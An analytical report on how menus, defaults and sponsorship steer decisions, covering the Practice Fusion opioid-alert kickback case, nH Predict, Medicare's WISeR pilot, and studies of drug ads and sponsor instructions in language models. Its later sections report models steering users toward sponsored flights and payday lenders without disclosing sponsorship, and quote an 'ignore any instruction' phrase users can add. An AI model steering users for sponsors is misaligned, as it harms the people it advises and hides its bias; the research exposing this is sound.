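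Prescribing trials are better evidence of how a preset affects prescriptions than an average across studies of food, energy and savings, especially when the researchers published their plan beforehand, as Bachhuber and colleagues did. Their 7.6 points is a safer starting estimate for an opioid preset than the 46 points from the tonsillectomy study. A hospital that needs a better figure can change the preset at half its clinics and compare them with the rest.

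### Alerts that doctors dismiss

High override rates are a good reason not to assume that doctors do whatever a screen suggests. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In the back-pain case, 69.5% of the doctors who saw a single alternative kept the opioid despite the alert.

High override rates are weak evidence that alerts have no effect. If an alert appears 100,000 times and doctors dismiss it 95% of the time, they still accept it 5,000 times. Some of those doctors would have made the same choice anyway, so the override rate doesn't show how many decisions the alert changed. To measure that, an auditor needs a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors didn't see the alert. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of decisions, since a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant warning has done the right thing.

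### Wrong advice from AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

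AI training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six written cases in 2025. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

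Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, so neither shows how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. The sepsis experiment also tested physicians without advice. They chose the plan that the model would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions, compared with 26.8% when physicians saw it as a single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues did not detect a smaller shift when the recommendation was poor. A third group saw only plans to avoid. When those warnings were mistaken, the share of physicians who picked one of the plans they warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A system can therefore steer doctors away from a good treatment that is still available.

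Stricter definitions give much lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, puts automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%, counting errors that were unlikely without the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians relied fully on wrong output in 49 cases and distrusted correct output in five. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

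The computer may not be the main reason wrong advice misleads doctors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. This supports the idea of implied endorsement, since a suggestion from any apparently competent source can make a doctor less cautious.

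*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found less cause for concern. Some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers then trained software to tell the specialists' notes on these patients from notes on other patients, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the researchers hadn't planted errors, and a test on all the notes together could miss a change that affected only a few patients.

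A biased menu's errors all favour the same options, unlike a chatbot's occasional mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and showing them visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect.

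## Clinical systems whose options were set by drug makers and insurers

Researchers in Jabbour's experiment biased the advice to see how clinicians would respond, whereas Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, biased its advice for money. It gave doctors its health-records software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid for alerts. Tens of thousands of clinicians used the software in millions of patient visits a month.

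One of those alerts, about pain, led in January 2020 to the first criminal case against a health-records vendor, Practice Fusion. The best account is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true and promised not to contradict. Prosecutors alleged more in the charges they filed with it, and the company did not admit everything in them.

### Selling the alert

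In 2013, Practice Fusion and the opioid maker began discussing software that would check patients for a history of substance abuse before doctors put them on long-term opioids. They dropped that idea and built an alert to raise sales of extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. The court papers call the company "Pharma Co. X", but Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) cites a Reuters report identifying it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Later that year, Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal crimes, one of which concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

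By 2015 the maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion's staff went to the maker's headquarters and proposed an alert for patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which are less dangerous and earned the maker less. One employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,100 per patient. Practice Fusion estimated the maker's return at 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. The same employee told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and talk the maker through it instead.

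In the charges, the Department of Justice (2020) alleges that the maker's marketers were more cautious, expecting 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids but a return of only 2 to 1, which they later cut to 1.31 to 1. The forecasts differ too much to be a reliable estimate of the alert's effect, but they leave little doubt that it was meant to increase sales of extended-release opioids.

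The two companies signed a contract in March 2016. The maker's marketing department paid $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past data. An auditor who read only the contract would have found nothing wrong, because both companies promised in it to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of the maker's own products. Yet notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for those products. Practice Fusion also admitted that it had offered a study partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

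The alert never named a brand, but the drug maker had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it would gain from almost any growth in that market.

### What doctors saw

The maker's director of online marketing asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. A few days later, the Practice Fusion employee selling the deal sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option, and the company's chief medical officer approved it. None of the three had experience treating pain with such drugs. According to the charges, marketers also helped choose the pain questionnaire and define chronic pain, while one of the maker's doctors noted that the companies "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

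The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts:

- The first asked the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
- The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- The third told the doctor to write a follow-up plan if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire.

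Someone who came in with a sprained ankle in March and a toothache in May could therefore get the third alert without having chronic pain.

The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical menu of ten entries, including exercise, physical therapy, talking therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. Another entry read "Opioid Therapy", followed by short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets.

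This menu had almost no menu loss, because the better treatments for back pain were all on it. But it didn't show that some options were less suitable than others. The label approved by the US drug regulator reserved the maker's leading product for severe pain when other treatments had failed or would be inadequate, but the menu offered extended-release opioids for patients with milder pain and for people who had never taken an opioid.

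The alert's trigger probably benefited the drug maker more than its menu of options did. In Tannenbaum's experiment, clinicians chose aggressive treatments less often when those treatments were grouped on a single line, as the opioids were here. But the alert also made doctors measure pain repeatedly, and prosecutors allege that the maker expected this to increase prescriptions.

Almost four months before the alert launched, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed opioids. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left out its recommendations. They took most of the menu from a medical journal article that was not meant as treatment advice, and added opioids at the drug maker's request.

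*Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), which the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote for companies that sell such software, argues that prosecutors discounted the research the companies had cited and relied on studies that suited their case. Guidelines do often disagree, and it is odd for a prosecutor to choose between them, but the objection is weak here because the alert also conflicted with the label on the maker's own drug.

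### What happened to prescribing

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times.

Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. It did not admit that the alerts were the reason. Prosecutors allege that they caused "tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions, but under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) the company had to concede that claim only if it broke the agreement. (A heading in the admitted statement does refer to "additional prescriptions", but the paragraphs under it mention only the higher rate.)

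The difference in prescribing rates is weak evidence that the alerts led doctors to prescribe more opioids. Doctors who see many patients in pain set off more alerts and prescribe more opioids, so the two groups would have differed even if every doctor had ignored the alerts. Neither document gives the size of the difference or compares similar patients.

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the drug maker that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch. This shift is more suggestive because the new CDC guideline should have pushed doctors the other way, but the comparison over time still had no control group.

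As with other alerts, this one could have had a serious effect even if clinicians usually overrode it. If it caused 50,000 extra prescriptions, that would be only one for every 4,600 times it appeared.

The two companies later presented a poster at a symposium. According to the charges, it showed that the share of care plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alert had also led doctors to write thousands more care plans each month, so the number mentioning opioids could still have risen. For example, if the total had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, plans mentioning opioids would have risen from 331 to 404. The poster had no figures for actual opioid prescriptions and didn't mention the marketing money.

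Practice Fusion's own data gave both companies reason to reconsider the alert. Only 39.17% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. These patients may have started with the worst pain, so the drugs could have been more useful than this figure suggests. One of the drug maker's lawyers, who heard these results at the December meeting, considered pausing the programme because it hadn't had a proper legal review. Practice Fusion then left the commercial purpose out of the materials it supplied for that review, and the alert ran for more than two years longer.

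### The Anti-Kickback Statute and the settlement

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully ask for or accept anything of value in return for recommending or arranging an order that a federal health programme pays for, even in part. Paying such a kickback is also a crime. Prosecutors don't have to show that the recommended drug was a bad choice or that any patient was harmed. This makes the statute useful in cases about option menus, where the effect on prescribing is hard to prove but the payment leaves records.

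The statute has limits that matter to an auditor. It covers only goods and services that federal programmes such as Medicare pay for, so it wouldn't apply to a seller who buys a place in an app whose users all pay for their own care. It also applies only to recommendations made in exchange for payment, which excludes a hospital that shortens its drug list to save money or a surgeon who sincerely favours surgery.

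Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeiture of the $959,700 it had received, and $118,642,000 to settle civil claims. The total is a poor measure of the harm from the pain alert because, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement also covered false statements made to get the software certified and thirteen other alert deals with drug companies. Officials alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the triggers and, in some cases, written the text.

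Practice Fusion did not admit those civil claims, and no court ruled on them. The public documents don't identify the thirteen alerts, so outsiders can't check whether they favoured poor treatments. Some could have been harmless or even useful. For example, Practice Fusion had also run an alert paid for by a vaccine maker, which might have helped patients who had missed a vaccine. Allscripts, which had since bought Practice Fusion, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the conduct came before the purchase.

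Sponsored alerts remained legal, but the agreement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent oversight organisation and get its approval before using any new one. The company also had to publish the underlying documents and report any kickbacks it found at other vendors. A reviewer with access to the sales emails could have stopped the pain alert, but one who saw only the screen and the contract might have approved it. The requirements lasted three years, which prosecutors could extend to five. They applied only to Practice Fusion, although the Anti-Kickback Statute covers other vendors too.

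In 2022 another records vendor, Modernizing Medicine, paid $45 million to settle allegations that included taking kickbacks from a pathology laboratory for steering users there. The settlement involved no finding of liability. A sponsor could make a similar deal to have its instructions put into an AI assistant, which may have no fixed screen for a reviewer to approve.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

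While a drug maker gains when doctors prescribe more, an insurer usually gains when patients receive less care, and its software can be biased toward less care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that AI systems help insurers sort claims and make coverage decisions, often with no human involved.

The best-known dispute is about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth used it in its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Each plan receives a fixed amount per member, so it keeps more money if a patient leaves a nursing home early. nH Predict compares a patient with past patients of similar age, living situation and physical abilities. It estimates how many days of care the patient will need and gives a target discharge date.

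A prediction like this can help a family plan for someone's return home, but it becomes a default when staff must justify any departure from it. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which left almost no room for a slow recovery if managers applied the target to each patient.

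Patients' families sued in November 2023. They allege that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors' judgement, that about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversals are poor evidence of whether the other 9,980 denials were right.

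UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could apply Medicare's criteria to every case and still lean towards the predicted date to meet a performance target.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the families' contract claims go ahead and dismissed the rest, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on whether the insurer broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. The ruling did not address how accurate nH Predict is, and a court could find for either side regardless of its accuracy.

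### WISeR and payment for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring prior approval. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. A doctor can skip the request, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

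The reviewer can respond to a request only with "provisional affirmation or non-affirmation", according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs WISeR, hopes the programme will help doctors steer patients towards better-value care. But a refusal of a spinal injection doesn't include an offer of physical therapy. The doctor has to suggest an alternative, try again or appeal.

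Medicare's usual contractors receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR's vendors receive a share of the money that their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes how the agency works out each payment. It starts from the average regional cost of the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality score. Leaving out the discount, which lowers the payment further:

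payment per refusal = average cost × payment rate × quality adjustment

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records about the programme, says the vendor receives up to 20% of the savings. If a procedure costs $5,000 on average and the vendor gets the full 20%, it earns $1,000 for each refusal and nothing for an approval. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, so a vendor with a poor score would still earn at least $900 for each refusal.

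CMS argues that other rules discourage wrongful refusals. The vendor loses its payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. It gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and it must cover the cost of every extra review. In the example, if a refusal led to $100 of extra reviewing, a vendor that cared only about this fee would still expect to profit from refusing unless the chance of a reversal was above 90%. CMS has stronger deterrents outside the formula. It audits the vendors and can withhold their pay or end their contracts. How well these deterrents work depends on how often the audits catch wrongful refusals.

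CMS's main defence is that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that a licensed clinician must review every refusal, though software alone can approve a request. Requiring review for refusals is a better safeguard than a rule that treats approvals and refusals alike. But a clinician who sees the software's conclusion first may be influenced by it, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were.

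### Approval rates in Texas

Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Out of every 100 requests, about 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those were approved later. These figures don't measure the software's error rate, because some of the 22 may have lacked paperwork at first, and the software may have passed others to a physician without recommending a refusal. To measure its errors, an auditor would need the software's recommendation for each request and an independent judgement of the same file.

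Private Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 92% of requests, compared with Cohere's 84%. CMS chose services for WISeR that it considered often wasteful, so a careful reviewer should refuse more of them. The gap therefore doesn't show whether Cohere refused too many requests or whether its refusals were right.

### What the released records contain

EFF has published two large sets of records. In the September 2026 release of about 1,000 pages, EFF found that two vendors had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, when the target was three. Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, had warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and planned to approve every request until it was. During that period, approval would have been the only permitted verdict,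 and the "AI review" would not have assessed any requests.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages of records on 27 October. They include letters from CMS to four of the six vendors, which Hanson describes in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Zyter, the Arizona vendor, that no decision letters had gone out. It questioned Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns", and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer because its online portal was late.

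Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said hadn't affected clinical review. EFF and a member of Congress say that CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan, but Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it had received no such order.

These letters are good evidence of delay and show CMS enforcing its rules, but they are weak evidence that the payment scheme caused wrongful refusals. A vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered, so a backlog looks more like poor preparation than a financial motive. Virtix's refusals fit a financial motive better, but nobody has published an independent check of those cases. EFF also asked for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but its list of the records released so far doesn't include any results.

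Delay can have the same effect as a refusal without anyone having to issue one. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Doctors with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so their comments don't show how common such cases are. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports similar complaints, as well as officials' view that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

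WISeR's legal and political future is undecided. GAO decided in May that CMS should have sent the programme's rules to Congress before they took effect, a finding about procedure, not the quality of the reviews. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

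### What each menu setter fixed

| | Practice Fusion's pain alert | nH Predict | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Repeated pain scores or chronic pain | A stay in a nursing home or similar care | A request or claim for one of 13 services |
| Options | Ten entries, with opioids beside safer treatments | A predicted number of days | Affirm or refuse |
| Default or pressure | Repeated prompts to measure and treat pain | Predicted discharge date, with reported staff targets | Vendor earns money only from refusals |
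| Who set it | Practice Fusion and the opioid maker | UnitedHealth's subsidiary | CMS |
| Who could gain | Both companies | The insurer | Medicare and its vendors |
| Status of the evidence | Purpose admitted, effect on prescribing not | Disputed in court | Payment rule public, effect on refusals unknown |

The biased option in the pain alert was visible, but the payment behind it was secret. An auditor of a similar system should therefore start with the vendor's contracts and sales emails. How WISeR's vendors earn their money is public, but outsiders can't see how their software reaches a recommendation, so an auditor of a system like WISeR should start with a sample of refused cases.

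Patients also differ in whether they can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone whose request is refused under WISeR should get a letter and can appeal, and a family that receives an early discharge date knows there is a problem. A patient who went home with an extended-release opioid because of the pain alert had a prescription from a trusted doctor and no reason to complain. Neither the patient nor the doctor knew who had paid for the alert. Only a federal investigation, part of it covert, revealed this, and Practice Fusion had repeatedly told the investigators that it had found nothing troubling.

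## AI assistants that carry advertising or sponsors' instructions

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software and earned part of its income from drug companies. The AI search service OpenEvidence is also free to doctors. According to an article quoted by EBSCO, which sells a rival product, OpenEvidence pays for this with advertising. That doesn't show that OpenEvidence lets advertisers influence its answers. But a sponsor can influence a language model through text that the user never sees, whereas Practice Fusion's sponsor had to put its option on a screen that doctors could read.

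### What the companies sell

On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence opened its hospital version to all US hospitals. They can connect it to their electronic records at no charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*), whatever records system they use (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Doctors can then ask about a patient without leaving the patient's record. Johns Hopkins, NYU Langone, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital were among the first to try it.

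OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to over 703,000 in June 2026, according to figures from the JAMA medical journals cited in a Taiwanese news report, *OpenEvidence 推免費電子病歷整合服務 全美醫院皆可串接* (康, 2026). The report says more than 65% of US physicians use the tool.

There is a good case for funding such a tool with advertising. A rural clinic with no budget for a subscription gets the same tool as Johns Hopkins, and its doctors might otherwise ask a general chatbot or nobody. Qiu and Mei accept that people with too much to read can benefit when a system shows them relevant products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that a platform that gives bad advice risks losing its users. But that risk restrains a company only if users can tell the advice has got worse.

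EBSCO gains if hospitals distrust free tools, but it bases its objection on another organization's rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to sell advertisements to run beside articles on the same product, and EBSCO says some AI tools for clinicians now do this.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US users of its free and low-cost Go plans. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click. They bid in an auction that gives weight to how well the advertisement fits the conversation, and OpenAI may also use a person's past chats to choose what to show. Qiu and Mei collected what the main companies stated about their assistants as of May 2026:

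| Assistant | What its owner states |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer for some users, with no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
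| Claude | No advertisements, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

In November 2026, WebMD Ignite, working with OpenAI, began offering ChatGPT advertising to US health systems (Pennic, 2026, *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*). Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advertising and large language models* that advertising through language models may affect patients' choices, because patients increasingly trust medical advice from these models.

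An advertisement can change a model's answer only if the model reads it. If other software adds the advertisement after the model has finished writing, it can't affect that answer, though it may still affect what the user does. But if the advertisement's text stays in the conversation, the model reads it along with the user's next question, and it could influence the next answer. A hospital that accepts a free assistant should therefore ask the vendor to promise in the contract that the model never reads advertising.

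### A drug advertisement in front of the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York tested what happens when a model reads an advertisement in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, and Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, describe the study's design and results.

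Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases. In the main experiment, a model read a case and had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes the researchers put a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, immediately before the case, without changing the patient or the four options. The advertisement described the drug but didn't ask the model to recommend it. The researchers ran 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and analysed 258,559 responses.

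Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities, which suits this design well. In simplified form:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the advertisement − chance without it

Models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it, a reported difference of 12.7 percentage points. The share rose from 0% to 100% in four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

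The advertisement's effect varied widely by company. It raised the advertised drug's share by more than 20 points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. Language models therefore don't inevitably respond strongly to advertising, and an average over 12 models is a poor guide to any one of them.

The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations from one acceptable drug to another. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or of supplements without good evidence, so the result is less alarming for patients' safety, although the shift would still benefit an advertiser.

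In some runs, the models also explained their choices. Only 29.9% of these responses mentioned the advertisement, with rates ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the others. Part of that gap is expected, because anyone recommending a drug will mention its strengths, which the advertisement also lists.

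The experiment is strong evidence that advertising text can change a model's choice of drug, but it can't show how often this happens in products people use. The researchers put the advertisement directly before the case, whereas OpenAI says it shows advertisements below the answer. Each conversation had only one advertisement and one question. The researchers tested the February 2026 versions of the models, which the companies have since replaced, and did not test specialised medical tools. They also did not study whether the answers changed doctors' prescriptions or patients' health.

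### Why a shift among good options is hard to notice

Suppose four drugs suit a patient equally well and the assistant recommends the advertised one. The doctor looks it up, finds it in the guideline and prescribes it. The doctor has no mistake to catch and never sees what the assistant would have recommended without the advertisement.

At the rates in Omar's experiment, 476 of every 1,000 patients would get the advertised drug, up from 350. If it cost $500 a year more than the alternatives (an invented figure), the 126 additional patients or their insurers would pay an extra $63,000 a year in total. Yet a reviewer who checked each answer against the guideline would pass all 1,000. The menu loss is zero because all four drugs are on the list. The ranking loss is also zero if the reviewer scores only medical benefit, and appears only if price counts too.

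High scores on medical exams don't rule out this kind of influence. An OpenEvidence model was the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Each question has one correct answer, so the test can't show which drug a model would recommend when several are suitable. Models' stated confidence doesn't help much in detecting the influence either, because the advertisement didn't change it in Omar's experiment.

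A small cue may be enough to sway a model when options look equal. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and ingredients. One brand was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a rating less than a tenth of a star higher, the models recommended it about half the time. So the brand name mattered mostly when the products were otherwise equal. An advertisement could work the same way, which would explain why Omar and colleagues saw shifts among suitable drugs and no clear shift towards unsuitable ones.

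Chu and Hou also found a way for sellers to influence answers without paying the assistant's owner. When they added authoritative marketing language, such as made-up clinical evidence, to an invented brand's description and kept everything else equal, the invented brand beat the real one in 73% of trials. A seller could put such claims on its own website for an assistant to find, and an auditor looking for payments would find none.

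Even an answer without advertising can favour certain sellers. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature Health* in which five models preferred familiar brands to other products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have raised drug costs substantially. The 35% in Omar's experiment is the right baseline for measuring the effect of an advertisement, but an impartial adviser wouldn't necessarily choose the drug that often.

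### Instructions to favour an airline

An operator can do more than show the model an advertisement. It can also use the system prompt to ask the model to favour a sponsored option, meaning one whose seller pays for its place in the advice.

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but left the decision to it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

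Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

The models did what the operator wanted, and a booking site could defend this by pointing out that shops often ask their staff to promote certain products. But shoppers can usually guess that a salesperson wants to sell, while the person in this experiment had asked an assistant for help. Wu and colleagues also worded the instruction as a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying.

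In another test, the user had already chosen an airline and asked the model to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight every time. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so an audit that only checked facts would have missed these problems.

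Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). Wealthy travellers who follow that advice still pay almost double for a similar flight, even if they will miss the money less. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. (This is a different Maier from the one who reanalysed the nudge studies.) Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two were older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The exact rate depends on which model grades the answers, but the main finding holds up.

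They also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. Here the instruction to favour the sponsor accounted for most of the steering, whatever the commission. An auditor therefore can't use the size of the payment to judge how strongly a model will steer people.

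An operator can use the system prompt to ask for fair advice, but this doesn't work reliably. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that such an instruction usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often, in some conditions over 90% of the time.

### Sponsored loans

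In Omar's experiment, advertising didn't clearly lead models to recommend unsuitable drugs. A direct instruction from the operator may be more dangerous. Wu and colleagues told the model to promote payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", and had a user in serious financial trouble ask it for advice. Payday lenders make very expensive short-term loans that can trap borrowers in debt.

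Every model in this test suggested the lenders in more than 60% of trials, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in at most 1%. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues counted these cases by searching for words such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at less than 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 contained a warning, the true figure could be as high as about 10%. Even then, the great majority of replies would still be promoting a loan.

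A model's behaviour with one sponsored product is a poor guide to its behaviour with another. GPT-5.1 never advertised a sponsored study service to someone who asked for help with a maths problem, but it recommended payday lenders 71% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the study service in 25% of replies and almost never mentioned the lenders. A hospital that tested an assistant with sponsored vitamins and saw no effect would still know little about how the assistant would treat sponsored opioids.

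### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves. They added one short request to the user's message in the flight experiment and left the system prompt alone. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
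| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

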